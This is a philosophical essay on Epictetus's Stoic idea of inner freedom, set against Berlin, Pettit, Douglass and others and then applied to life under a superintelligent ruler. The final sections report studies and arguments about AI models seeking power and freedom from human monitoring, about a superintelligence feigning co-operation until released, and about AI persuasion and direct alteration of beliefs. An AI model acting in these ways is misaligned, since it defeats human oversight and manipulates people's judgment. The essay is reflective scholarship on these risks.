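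Berlin has a better argument, which does not depend on anybody's motives. If freedom meant being able to do what you wish, you could become freer by getting rid of wishes, and a tyrant could liberate his subjects by conditioning them to want only the life he had designed for them. They would probably feel free, as Epictetus feels freer than his master, but Berlin says the tyrant would have created the opposite of political freedom. Berlin concludes that liberty depends on what a person could do, including things he does not currently want to do. A slave whose master locks him in a storeroom loses some liberty even if he is happy to stay there.

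Epictetus could accept this and reply that Berlin means liberty of the body, which is an external. Their real disagreement is about how much this liberty matters. Berlin admits that self-denial can bring integrity, serenity and spiritual strength. But he says that a man who locks himself indoors to escape an enemy is freer than if the enemy had captured him, but not freer than if he had beaten the enemy. He adds that someone who keeps destroying everything through which the world can hurt him will end in suicide. This is uncomfortably close to Epictetus's remark that the door is open, meaning that a person can always choose to die.

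Berlin's other fear is that rulers will exploit the idea of a true, rational self. They can tell a man that his real self wants what they are forcing on him, so he is free even while they force him. Philo came close to this when he said that servitude was the greatest good for fools. Epictetus gives rulers much less help, because he held that force moves only the body and cannot make anyone free.

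### Pettit and the friendly doorkeeper

In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit starts from Berlin's point about shrinking desires and develops a stricter definition of freedom. For the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, a person is free if he can take the option he prefers. Berlin replied in effect that every door must be open, since otherwise a prisoner could free himself by deciding that he liked his cell. Pettit thinks freedom also requires that there be "no powerful doorkeepers".

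Pettit's argument copies Berlin's. Suppose a doorkeeper dislikes you and is about to shut one of the doors. If freedom only required open doors, you could make yourself free by flattering him until he left them all open. Pettit finds this absurd, so he defines freedom as the absence of domination. Domination means being exposed to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if that power is never used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to a republican tradition going back to Rome. People in this tradition equated freedom with having no one standing over them, not even a benevolent despot, and with being able to look others in the eye without fear or deference.

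Epictetus also thought that fawning was no way to become free. Pettit could illustrate his own view with Epictetus's examples of Caesar's anxious friend and the slave enjoying the Saturnalia. But Epictetus thinks Caesar's friend will be free once he no longer wants what Caesar gives out, while Pettit thinks he will be free once Caesar can no longer take it away, for example because a court can stop him.

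Epictetus would call a wise slave with a kind master free, but Pettit would not, because the master could sell him tomorrow. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838 and became a leading abolitionist, once worked for a man called Freeland, whom he considered decent. *The Spirit of a Free Man* (*The Public Interest*, 2000) reports that Freeland's goodness only made Douglass long more to be his own master. This does not refute Epictetus, who would say that Douglass was still attached to something outside his control. But Douglass had served both a good master and a terrible one, and he did not think a good master was enough.

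Some defenders of Berlin's view, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that a doorkeeper's power matters only to the extent that it makes interference likely. On their account, a master who would certainly never interfere takes away very little freedom. This reply has some force against Pettit's general view, since nearly everyone lives among people who could harm them. It is much weaker when applied to slavery, because no slave could be certain that his master would never interfere, or know who would own him next.

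### Knowing one's worth and claiming nothing

A person can have a master without having a servile character. The American philosopher Thomas Hill tried to define servility in *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). One of his examples is a black man who steps aside for white people and does not complain when less qualified whites get the jobs he should have had, because he thinks he is owed less than they are. Another is a wife who wears the clothes her husband likes and moves to a new city when he wants to, because she believes that serving him is her proper role. Hill thinks that they either misunderstand their moral rights or value them too little. Deference alone is not servile, since a man might bow and shuffle to protect his children, or to gain time for a revolt, while knowing what he is owed.

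A slave woman who took Epictetus to heart would believe that she was a child of Zeus and her mistress's equal by nature. She would do her mistress's hair every morning without resentment, but would accept a flogging rather than lie for her. If asked whether her mistress wronged her by owning her, she would say that this was her mistress's concern.

She does not think she counts for less than other people or that her purpose is to serve, but she claims nothing for herself. By Hill's definition she is servile in one respect, because either she does not believe she has a right not to be owned, or she thinks the right protects nothing important. Hill argues, following Kant, that people who respect morality must also respect their own place in it as holders of rights.

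"Servile" still seems the wrong word, since it suggests that she thinks too little of herself. Her mistake is about what her worth entitles her to. An equally calm woman might know that her mistress owed her freedom and keep quiet only because she would gain nothing by speaking. She would not be making that mistake, though her mistress would notice no difference between the two women.

### Protest as evidence

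The philosopher Bernard Boxill thinks that someone in her position has a reason to speak up even if it will change nothing. In *Self-Respect and Protest* (1976), he argues that people who respect themselves want to be sure that they do. A person who always behaves submissively cannot easily be sure, because she may have started out pretending and come to mean it. Open protest gives her some evidence, because a servile person would not insist that somebody had wronged her.

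Boxill was taking up a dispute between Booker T. Washington and W. E. B. Du Bois, the leading black American thinkers of around 1900. Washington, born a slave, disliked continual protest about wrongs that people could not put right themselves, because he thought it relied on other people's sympathy. His reasons often sound Stoic. He wrote that nobody could degrade a black American except himself. In an 1896 speech quoted in The Public Interest, he said that unjust laws injure the white man and only "inconvenience the Negro". He said that lynching brought physical death to one man and moral death to the thousands responsible.

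Washington is the best modern case of someone combining a near-Stoic belief with political accommodation, and Du Bois thought he was giving up political rights that black Americans could not do without. But Douglass had talked in much the same way as Washington. When a friend asked how he felt when people jeered at him in the street because of his colour, he said he felt as if an ass had kicked and hit nobody. Diogenes Laertius has Socrates make nearly the same joke when somebody kicks him (2.21). Douglass spent his life protesting, so he and Washington drew opposite political lessons from the belief they shared. There is no sign that either man got it from the Stoics.

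People cannot always judge their own will in private, though a Stoic might say they can, and object that Boxill's protester wants an audience. Stockdale, who had trained in Epictetus, could not always have known whether his answers under torture were involuntary reactions or decisions. Epictetus also wanted evidence. Higginson quotes him as saying that books are full of Stoic arguments, and that the school needs a man whose actions bear witness to his doctrines. But the evidence Epictetus had in mind was usually a refusal to do something shameful, whereas Boxill wants people to say that somebody has done something shameful to them.

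### A senator who would not keep quiet

One of Epictetus's favourite examples of refusal was also a protest. In *Discourses* 1.2, Vespasian, emperor from 69 to 79, sends word to the senator Helvidius Priscus not to attend the Senate. Helvidius answers that the emperor can expel him, but that he must attend as long as he is a member. Vespasian tells him to attend but say nothing, and Helvidius agrees, provided that nobody asks for his opinion. Vespasian says that he must ask, and Helvidius replies that he must then say what seems right. When Vespasian threatens to kill him, Helvidius asks when he ever claimed to be immortal. He says that the emperor's part is to kill and his own is to die without trembling.

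Vespasian banished the senator Helvidius Priscus and later had him killed. Epictetus imagines somebody asking what good Helvidius did, being only one man, and answers that he did what the purple does for a tunic, by standing out as a fine example. Another senator, he says, would have thanked the emperor for excusing him from the Senate, but Vespasian would never have needed to keep such a man away, since he would have sat there like a jug or said whatever he knew the emperor wanted.

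Helvidius could not have behaved like this if he had been afraid of exile or death. In his case the doctrine plainly made resistance easier, and emperors seem to have noticed, since Vespasian and Domitian both expelled philosophers. But when someone asks Epictetus whether philosophers teach people to despise kings, he denies it (1.29). He says the king may have his body, property and reputation, and may accuse him if he ever tells anyone to fight the king for these, but he will not give up his opinions.

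Epictetus's Helvidius defends his own conduct as a senator but does not object to the existence of emperors. The real Helvidius may have gone further. The historian Cassius Dio, who disliked him, says that he was always denouncing monarchy and praising democracy.

Helvidius's office required him to speak, but hardly anything in a slave's position required a slave to speak, and Epictetus tells no story in which a slave tells his master that he must say what he thinks of slavery.

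### Toussaint and Higginson

A striking claim about Epictetus and resistance is that he influenced Toussaint L'Ouverture, the former slave who led the revolution in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. Higginson, who had commanded a Union regiment of former slaves in the American Civil War, says in his preface that it felt natural to go from their camp to studying Epictetus, because Toussaint, their "great exemplar", had made the works of his fellow slave "a favorite manual".

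Higginson gives no source. He may well have got the story from Wendell Phillips, another Boston abolitionist, who had put Epictetus first among Toussaint's favourite books in a popular lecture of 1861. The two men moved in the same circles and shared a cause, so Phillips's lecture is weak support. Neither had known Toussaint, who died in a French prison in 1803. Abolitionists also had good reason to like the story, because it gave the black general the reading of an educated gentleman and linked him to the most famous slave in philosophy. The story may be true, since Toussaint could read and French translations of Epictetus existed, but it is not well attested.

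Even if Toussaint did read Epictetus, it is hard to know what difference it made. Phillips's list also includes the Abbé Raynal, who warned in his history of European colonies that the slaves would one day find a leader to avenge them. If a book made Toussaint a revolutionary, Raynal's is the more likely one. Epictetus could have given him composure. Toussaint also did not conclude that everyone should be free to do as they liked. In 1800 he ordered former slaves back to the plantations to work for wages under military discipline.

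### Douglass's fight with Covey

Douglass left a much better record of what resistance did to a slave's sense of his own worth. In 1834, when he was about sixteen, his owner hired him out to Edward Covey, a poor farmer known for breaking difficult slaves. Covey worked and whipped him to the limit of his endurance. Douglass wrote that after a few months he was broken "in body, soul and spirit", he no longer wanted to read, and slavery had turned a man into a brute. One day he collapsed from the heat, and Covey kicked and beat him because he could not get up. Douglass went to his owner for help and got none.

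Douglass then decided to obey every order he could, but to defend himself if Covey tried to beat him again. When Covey next tried to tie him up, Douglass fought him for about two hours, mostly by holding him off, and Covey could not win. Nobody whipped Douglass again in his remaining four years as a slave. Douglass thought Covey kept quiet about the fight to protect his reputation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frederick Douglass* quotes his two main accounts of what the fight meant. In his 1845 autobiography, he says that it revived his sense of his own manhood, and that however long he remained a "slave in form", he would never again be a "slave in fact". Epictetus could have agreed with nearly all of this. Like him, Douglass distinguishes legal slavery from a kind that depends on a person's own spirit. They also agree about how a person escapes the second kind, since Douglass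 says in his 1855 autobiography that he had reached the point of not being afraid to die, and that this made him a free man in fact.

But in the second book Douglass also writes that "A man, without force, is without the essential dignity of humanity," which Epictetus would have rejected. Douglass adds that human nature can pity a helpless man but not honour him, and cannot pity him for long if he shows no sign of power. He says that he was nothing before the fight and a man after it. For Epictetus, the strength to hold off a farmer is an external, and a slave without force has as much shared worth as his master.

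If Douglass meant the sentence literally, it implies that his aunt Hester had no dignity, which is a monstrous conclusion. In the first whipping he remembered, their master had tied her wrists to a hook in the ceiling, so she could not have fought back. The literal reading would also undercut Douglass's case against slavery, which was that black Americans had natural rights simply because they were human, whether or not they fought back.

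Douglass probably meant something closer to status dignity, since his lines about honour and pity describe how people react to someone. On this reading, he was right that people tend to despise those who never resist, and Epictetus treated too lightly how hard it is to keep respecting yourself when everyone around you despises you. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that by 1855 Douglass had broken with William Lloyd Garrison, the abolitionist leader whose pacifism had constrained the earlier book, and was recommending force against slavery.

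The order of events in Douglass's account is harder for Epictetus to explain than the sentence about force. Epictetus tells his students to train their judgments before anyone threatens them. Covey had wrecked Douglass's judgment, and Douglass says he had nearly forgotten about liberty because he was thinking only of staying alive. He regained his self-respect by physically fighting for control of his own body, which Epictetus thought a person should give up without a fight. A Stoic could answer that Douglass had already changed his judgment when he decided to defend himself, and that the fight only confirmed it. That is possible, but Douglass credited the fight. He was describing one experience, years later and to persuade readers, so his account does not prove that others would recover in the same way.

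### Harriet Jacobs in the crawlspace

Harriet Jacobs, a slave in North Carolina, resisted mainly by hiding. Her master, whom she calls Dr Flint in *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861), sexually harassed her for years. She escaped from him in 1835 and spent nearly seven years under the roof of her grandmother's house, in a crawlspace too low to stand up in.

Gray and Johnson, in *Stoicism* (2022), a chapter of their book *Phenomenology of Black Spirit*, set Jacobs's life beside Hegel's account of the Stoic. On their reading, she turned inward because the space allowed little else, and so gained a sense of herself that did not depend on Dr Flint's desires. They take this as a sign that she had something beyond the dependence Hegel ascribes to the slave. They also discuss Booker T. Washington, who turned to education, and Ida B. Wells, a journalist who campaigned against lynching.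 Hegel might have called both of them Stoics, but Gray and Johnson think this is not quite accurate, because Washington and Wells turned inward to a community, away from white people's opinions and towards other black people.

This fits Jacobs very well. She had two small children, and she hoped that if she disappeared Dr Flint would sell them to someone kinder. A trader acting for their father did buy them. She bored small holes in the wall of her hiding place to watch them, and wrote letters for friends to post from the North so that Dr Flint would look for her there.

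Jacobs wrote that her master had power and law on his side, that she had a determined will, and that there was might in each. This is close to Epictetus's own view of the will. But he classed children as externals, which he thought a free person should be ready to lose, and Jacobs used her will to hold out for seven years because she would not treat her children that way.

### Inner freedom as a defence of slavery

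If the doctrine suited masters as well as its critics suspect, we would expect masters to have used it. Philo's remarks about fools are the clearest ancient example, but the American defenders of slavery mostly relied on other arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of Douglass describes two of them, that black people were less than fully human and that slavery was a kindly, fatherly system that benefited both races. Anyone making the first argument would have found the Stoics awkward to cite, since they held that all human beings share the same reason.

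Christians used a similar idea of inner freedom against people who sought legal freedom. In 1525, rebellious German peasants demanded an end to serfdom, arguing that Christ had redeemed everyone. Martin Luther answered in his *Admonition to Peace* that they were making Christian freedom a matter of the flesh, and that a slave can have Christian freedom just as a prisoner or a sick man can. A follower of Epictetus could have given the same answer, except that Epictetus never told slaves they were wrong to want freedom, only that it would not make them happy. American slaves later heard much preaching of this kind, and The Public Interest notes that Douglass attacked the Christianity that taught black people to be politically passive.

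Luther's reply shows how a true statement about inner freedom can do harm. A sick man can be a good Christian, but nobody thinks that is a reason to leave his illness untreated. The peasants were asking their lords to end their serfdom, and Luther told them that it did not affect their souls.

### Submission or resistance

Believing that nothing good depends on a master takes away the fear that keeps most people obedient, but it also takes away much of the grievance, because someone who has lost nothing important has less to fight for. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on what else the person believes she ought to do. Helvidius thought that a senator must speak, Douglass believed in natural rights, and Jacobs was committed to her children. None of them got these commitments from the idea that the will is free in chains, though it may have helped them do what they believed they should.

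A consistent follower of Epictetus will refuse to do wrong on someone else's orders, whatever the consequences for her, but will mostly accept wrongs that others do to her. If she were a slave, she would work reliably in the fields but refuse to give false testimony for her master. This matches the ancient record fairly well. Several Stoic senators defied emperors and died for it, and there is no known case of Stoics organising a slave revolt.

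But that record comes almost entirely from the upper classes. If slaves other than Epictetus learned from Stoicism to bear their lives quietly, or to run away without fear, nobody wrote it down.

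## Human worth under a superintelligent ruler

Stoics had many grievances against the masters and emperors they obeyed or defied. A ruler whose subjects had no grievance except being ruled would test Epictetus's doctrine in a different way.

Suppose a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual task, governs the world. It keeps people fed, healthy and safe, runs fair courts, and never orders anyone to do anything shameful. Nobody can remove it or switch it off. The law paper *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) notes that superintelligence is still hypothetical, and a perfectly behaved one is even more so. The people under it would not legally be slaves. In the terms Diogenes Laertius records, they would be subordinate without being anyone's possession, like sailors under a captain, except that sailors can leave the ship at the next port.

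Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, asks how a sentient superintelligence might judge humanity. Al-Rodhan, in *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, warns that moral reasoning may lose its role once people treat human judgment as inferior to a machine's. The blog essay *Copilot’s Artistic Depiction of a Future with Superintelligence* (2026) calls dignity the ethical constraint that must govern unequal power.

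Writers who apply Stoicism to AI have addressed other questions. Murray (2017), in *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents*, uses it to consider how to design artificial agents. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *stoicism and distributed responsibility in ai systems*, uses Epictetus's distinction between what is and is not up to us to discuss individual responsibility as AI advances. None of these writers applies Epictetus's account of worth to people ruled by a superintelligence, so the application that follows is new reasoning, not a published position.

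### Beside a greater mind

The Stoics said that Zeus is no better than the human Dion if both are wise. This doesn't settle how most people would compare with a superintelligence, because hardly anyone is wise and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be. The case for ordinary people's equal worth has to rest on the claim that everyone with reason has the same worth. If any being with enough reason has that worth in full, the arrival of a greater mind doesn't change it. If worth grows with the amount of reason, a superintelligence would be worth more than any human being, perhaps by as wide a margin as people think separates them from dogs.

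Schwitzgebel (2023) describes the same choice in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*. He imagines an AI system that could feel a trillion times more pleasure than any human, or one whose achievements people could understand no better than a sea turtle understands cryptocurrency. He asks whether we should save such a system before ourselves in an emergency, as we would save a baby before a dog in a house fire, and whether we should give up our right to equal representation in government. Alternatively, moral status may be a threshold that humans have already crossed, with everyone past it having equal status. He leaves the question open.

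Epictetus would choose the threshold view, since he thought that intelligence has no length or height. There is a good reason to agree with him even without his theology. Anyone who says that a superintelligence matters more because it reasons better has to explain why a brilliant person does not matter more than a slow one. They could answer that the differences between human beings are too small to count, but then they have to say how large a difference must be, and it is hard to see what they could base the figure on. The example of people saving a baby from a fire rather than a dog does not help them, because a newborn reasons no better than a dog.

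The view that worth comes in degrees would also bring back Aristotle's natural slave, who has enough reason to follow orders but not to direct his own life. That description might fit everybody beside a superintelligence. People might understand its explanation of a new tax law or cancer treatment but never be able to devise such things themselves. The Stoics answered Aristotle by denying that any human being was like this, which is less convincing when people are compared with a machine. Epictetus offers a better answer. He thought a person can direct his own life if he can ask whether an impression is true and whether an act is shameful. People can do that without being able to design a tax system, and they do not lose the ability when something more intelligent appears.

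The Stoics' own view of animals poses a harder problem. They thought animals exist to serve rational beings, and a superintelligence could reason the same way about us. Van Belle lists principles that such a being might hold, including giving fewer rights and resources to less sentient species. He has high confidence in this one, though he says his list has no empirical support and his confidence levels are subjective.

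A Stoic would reply that human beings have reason and animals do not. But a superintelligence might have some further capacity that humans lack as completely as cows lack reason. The Stoics ruled this out because they believed that gods and human beings share one reason, with nothing above it. Without that belief, the best argument for human worth is that a ruler can give us reasons, and we can accept them, reject them, argue back or ask it to justify itself. Cows cannot do this, and we could still do it whatever other capacities the ruler had.

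None of this depends on whether the machine itself has worth. Schwitzgebel assumes that an AI system with no conscious experience falls far short of being a person. If he is right, a superintelligence without conscious experience could govern the world and not matter morally at all.

### Dignity as a quality

The word "dignity" can be confusing because people use it both for something everyone has equally and for something that comes in degrees. Bostrom (2008), in *Dignity and Enhancement*, separates human dignity, which many philosophers think all persons have equally, from social status and from "dignity as a quality". Dignity as a quality is a kind of excellence, like nobility, that some people have more of than others. Elephants and redwood trees can have it too. Bostrom takes his description from the Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who associated dignity with composure, self-contained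 serenity and being out of reach of corrupting interference.

Kolnai's dignified person sounds much like the free person Epictetus describes. But this dignity is closer to what the Stoics called goodness than to the worth everyone shares, although it comes in degrees and the strict Stoics held that goodness does not. Someone with hardly any composure can have very little of this dignity and still have as much shared worth as anyone else.

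Bostrom considers what would happen to human dignity if people made machines that surpassed human genius in every way. He says that humans may take some dignity from belonging to the same species as Michelangelo and Einstein, and that becoming the second most advanced species "sounds like a demotion". But he warns against confusing rank with dignity. Human rank would fall, at least if thinking ability determined it, but dignity might not fall with it. He suggests that human dignity might even rise, because we would belong to a club of all earthly life with some extremely illustrious members. He allows that people at the top of their fields could lose something, if being at the top carries a special dignity.

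Epictetus would agree about rank but would probably reject this last concession. Just as Epaphroditus's cobbler became important without becoming wiser, a great mathematician could become unimportant without becoming more foolish. The value people set on themselves is a different matter. The senator Agrippinus refused to perform for Nero because he wanted to stand out like the purple in a tunic, and no machine, however clever, could have refused on his behalf. But he would have nothing to refuse if his ruler never ordered anything shameful.

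Kolnai objected to a similar idea in the French philosopher Condorcet, who foresaw a rational and scientific world with no opportunity for heroic virtue. The Stoics need not fear that virtue itself would disappear, because they thought a brave man is just as brave when a fly bites him as in battle. But Boxill argued that people need evidence of their own self-respect, and people whom nobody ever asked to do wrong would have little evidence of what they would refuse.

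### Persuasion experiments

When a man threatened to chain him, Epictetus replied that not even Zeus could overpower his will. A superintelligence that governed well would not need chains and could try to persuade people instead.

The best recent evidence on how well AI systems persuade comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments in which 6,923 online participants held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, usually for about 15 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

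The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversations did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary recruits and about 13 points for the AI systems. Of the participants who had started out against the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group. Forty-three of the debaters then practised for about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. They did only one point better, which could have been chance.

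In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI system or to a professional canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence a person and the AI by about 21 pence.

The experiments used commercial chatbots, which were far from superintelligent and did not compel anyone. The participants who changed their answers presumably did so because something struck them as true, which is all Epictetus means by assent, and just over half of the AI's opponents did not adopt its position. The experiments therefore do not contradict his doctrine on this point.

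They give less support to his belief that people can guard their assent by examining their impressions. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought the partner had made things up. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. Participants seem to have accepted claims that looked true to them without being able to tell whether they were.

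The AI systems answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Epictetus told his students to make an impression wait a little so that they could see what it was, and nobody can do that with 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. But opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade quickly, and the AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders' did, so a lack of time to think may not explain the AI's lead. More claims may simply persuade better.

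But both effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the proposals again. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect. A single chat with a stranger is also a poor model of government, because a ruler could talk to people every day from childhood and choose what else they read. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is still unknown whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

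### Winning assent and going round it

On Epictetus's definition, a teacher who proves a theorem and a swindler who sells a fake cure both win assent without compelling it. The proof convinces a student by showing her why the theorem is true, and she can recheck the steps and change her mind if she finds a mistake. The swindler's patter would work just as well whatever was in the bottle, and he does his best to stop the buyer from finding out what is. Winning assent by argument therefore means relying on reasons that bear on the truth, and leaving the other person able to discover that the reasons are bad. The chatbots fell somewhere between the teacher and the swindler, because they gave people a great deal of information, but false information would apparently have persuaded them about as well.

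A superintelligence might control people without saying anything. Al-Rodhan lists cognitive manipulation and brain-computer interfaces, which link a brain directly to a machine, among its possible means of control. Suppose it used such an interface to make the thought "the ruler's decisions are best" seem obviously true to a woman whenever it crossed her mind. She would assent to this impression because it seemed true. According to the letter of Epictetus's account, nobody would have compelled her, but she would have lost everything that the claim about compulsion was supposed to protect.

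Epictetus never had to consider a ruler that could alter a person's beliefs directly, because Roman masters had no such power. A master who beat a slave senseless got no willing false testimony out of him. A ruler that could change a single belief and leave the rest alone would get that testimony from someone who could still work, talk and reason about everything else. The claim that no ruler can get the assent it wants without the person's own judgment holds against a master who can only flog, but it fails against a ruler that can alter the judgment itself.

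A Stoic could answer that the altered judgment is not really the woman's. Even Zeus cannot make my choice for me, because then it would not be mine, and the same might hold for beliefs. But everyone's judgments come partly from outside, at least through upbringing, so the Stoic has to explain what makes some of them a person's own.

Bostrom discusses a related case, someone who stays calm under stress only because she takes an antidepressant. He thinks that whether the calm is truly hers depends on such things as whether she chose the drug and whether that choice represents her deepest wishes. By this test, the belief the ruler implants in the woman is not her own, because she did not choose to have it. But a ruler that could implant the belief could also implant the wish to have it. Neither she nor anyone who talked to her would then find anything wrong, and only the way she came to believe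 it would show that the belief was not hers.

Epictetus thought that reason can examine its own earlier judgments, which is how a person brought up to be a coward or a slave can come to think differently. Teaching, and even relentless persuasion, can leave this ability intact. A ruler who altered people so that they could not doubt a belief would remove the ability, at least for that belief, and could reasonably be said to be bypassing their judgment rather than persuading them.

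Bostrom worries about changes to people's emotions that would take away their ability to rebel against unworthy conditions. His example is soma, the drug that keeps people content in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. He is mostly thinking of people who choose such changes for themselves, but even a kind ruler might supply them to make its subjects happy.

A ruler that accepted Stoic ethics would have an even stronger motive to interfere. If virtue is the only good, the best thing it could do for people would be to install virtue in them. The Stoics would object that virtue is a kind of knowledge, and that someone who is merely unable to steal does not know why stealing is wrong. This rules out installing obedience, but it applies less easily to a device that gave people real understanding, which they could then examine and reject like anything else they had learned. Such a device would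 be more like compulsory schooling than like soma, the drug in *Brave New World*. The objection to it would have to be that nobody had asked people whether they wanted it, and the Stoic account of worth does not contain that objection.

### Zeus, Caesar and a machine that people built

Epictetus thought that a person could obey Zeus and still be free, because Zeus is perfectly rational and provident, and human reason is a part of his. Some people might expect a superintelligence to meet the same standard. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) attributes to the philosopher David Chalmers the view that if rationality and morality go closely together, as Kant thought, machines with superhuman morality should be benevolent.

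The Stoics also believed that perfect reason and virtue go together, but by reason they meant knowing what is good. The "intelligence" in "superintelligence" means skill at intellectual tasks. A Stoic would say that a system that pursued a bad goal brilliantly was not rational at all, so no test of a system's abilities could show that it was the kind of ruler Epictetus had in mind. Van Belle does not assume that morality increases with intelligence. He has low confidence that it increases with sentience, because power corrupts and a system could become very powerful without becoming any more conscious.

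People would also have made this ruler, or the systems that made it, and nobody yet has a precise way of giving an AI system a character. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, had a model criticise and rewrite draft answers using a written set of principles, known as a constitution, and then trained language models on the rewritten answers. One constitution described a virtuous agent in the tradition of Aristotle, with a sense of its own worth. Another described a subordinate agent modelled on Aristotle's natural slave, and a third was a general mixture of principles for being helpful and harmless.

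The more Del Pinal and colleagues trained models on the virtuous constitution, the more those models endorsed and showed behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful system, such as seeking power or freedom from human monitoring. The subordinate models showed the least of this behaviour, but they were the easiest to get to help with crimes and other harmful requests. All the models were far weaker than a superintelligence, and the virtuous constitution praised autonomy, so it is not very surprising that models trained on it sought more of it. A Stoic constitution might have had a different effect, because Stoic virtue does not require power. Even so, the experiment gives little support to the hope of creating a ruler as good as the Stoics' Zeus by training a model on a written description of one.

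Murray's paper comes closest to a plan for a Stoic machine. He argues that people should judge an AI system by its internal states, not its results, just as the Stoics judged people. He then translates the four main Stoic virtues into features of a system. Justice includes not misleading people even when the system would gain by it, and courage includes saying how uncertain it is. Temperance includes limits on how hard the system pursues its goals, and perhaps openness to correction, which Murray suggests could be a form of modesty.

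On Murray's account, a ruler that nobody can correct seems to lack one of the Stoic virtues, however well it governs. He also argues that good results alone are not a reason to trust it, because a superintelligence under tight restrictions might plan to co-operate only until people released it. Even decades of good government would not show whether a ruler was good or was waiting for a chance to stop co-operating. The Stoics had no such doubts about Zeus, because they believed in his goodness before they looked at how he ran the world.

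Epictetus tells people that they are children of Zeus, who cares for them as a father. With a superintelligence, people would be more like the parents, and Van Belle doubts that an artificial being would feel any special obligation to its makers.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) also contrasts a god with a machine, arguing that believers presumed God, as a judge, had reasons and that they could petition him for them, while a machine authority has none to give and can only dictate. This overstates the difference between a machine and the Stoic god. Epictetus's Zeus does not explain to a father why his child died, and a superintelligence could produce an explanation of anything. It would be hard to know whether the explanation was its real reason, and whether it was any good.

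Epictetus had a category for powerful rulers who are not gods, and a superintelligence belongs in it. For a Stoic, God's will is whatever happens, since God and fate are the same. Wanting what God wants therefore means accepting events that nobody could have prevented. A ruler's decree is only an order, which people can question, resist or disobey. The ruler's existence might be fate, but so might Caesar's, and Epictetus never told his students to want whatever Caesar wanted. He told them to let Caesar have their bodies and property and to keep their own opinions. Under a superintelligence, this advice would mean paying its taxes, obeying its ordinary rules and never agreeing that it was right merely because it was in charge.

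A reply to Bostrom in The New Atlantis (2008) reports Kolnai's view that the most important thing is to bear what comes, without having to agree to it or learn to like it. Epictetus, by contrast, wants people to welcome what Zeus sends. Kolnai's attitude is safer under a ruler whose goals are uncertain.

### Handing over control

Political power is an external in Stoicism, and Epictetus made fun of people who chased it, pointing out how badly Caesar's friends slept. A critic could therefore argue that, on the Stoic view, a company or government that handed the world over to a superintelligence would take nothing that mattered from anybody and would not need to justify itself. The critic could use Epictetus's point about Caesar's friends to answer anyone who objected.

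The reply to a similar argument about slavery also works here. People can have a complaint without having lost any worth. Their worth means that others ought not to dispose of them without good reason, and whoever does so treats them as less than they are. Gero argued that the city of Birmingham wronged Martin Luther King by claiming a power over him that it did not have. A company that transferred the government of everyone on earth to a superintelligence would be making a much larger claim of the same kind. If having a much cleverer ruler made people worth less, their complaint would weaken as the ruler became cleverer. The complaint does not weaken, so a person born two hundred years into the ruler's reign would have as good a claim to an explanation as anyone alive when it began.

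People would also have claims against the ruler itself, most obviously that it should not deceive them or alter their minds. But it is unclear who would hear those claims. *From Slaves to Synths* raises the question of who would still be the regulator once the regulated systems surpass human beings. A slave could not bring a case before a magistrate on the ground that he was a son of Zeus, and people under a superintelligence could bring one only to courts it controlled.

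The Stoic account also gives people no share in decisions. Dion, if he is wise, is as good as Zeus, but he has no say in how the universe is run, and no Stoic thought he should. Chrysippus's argument that only the wise are fit to rule did not justify the rule of actual kings. The first ruler it justified would be a superintelligence with perfect knowledge of good and evil, and a consistent follower of Chrysippus would have to want such a superintelligence to rule.

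Epictetus comes closest to supplying what is missing when he remarks that rational beings cannot secure their own good without contributing to the common good. A ruler that did everything for people would leave them less to contribute. They could still look after their children and friends, but the town councillor whose duties he describes would have no work. Epictetus does not conclude that anyone has a right to such work.

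Aristotle is more helpful here, although he defended slavery. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) attributes to him the argument that servitude is bad for a complete human being, even one who has chosen it. According to the article, Aristotle classed human beings with ants as social animals that need no ruler, and thought that each person could be his own master. If running one's own life alongside others is part of living well, then people under even the best superintelligence would be missing something good. Epictetus could not accept this, because it makes a good life depend on something a ruler can take away. McCord, in *Tool or Tyrant*, defines autonomy as freedom of both mind and action, and Epictetus promises only freedom of mind.

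The account also does not protect people from domination. In the example nobody can remove the ruler, so by Pettit's definition it dominates everyone, however kind it is. Carter and Kramer would ask how likely it is to interfere. People might one day be more certain of this than any slave was, if they understood how the machine works, but they do not yet understand such systems nearly well enough.

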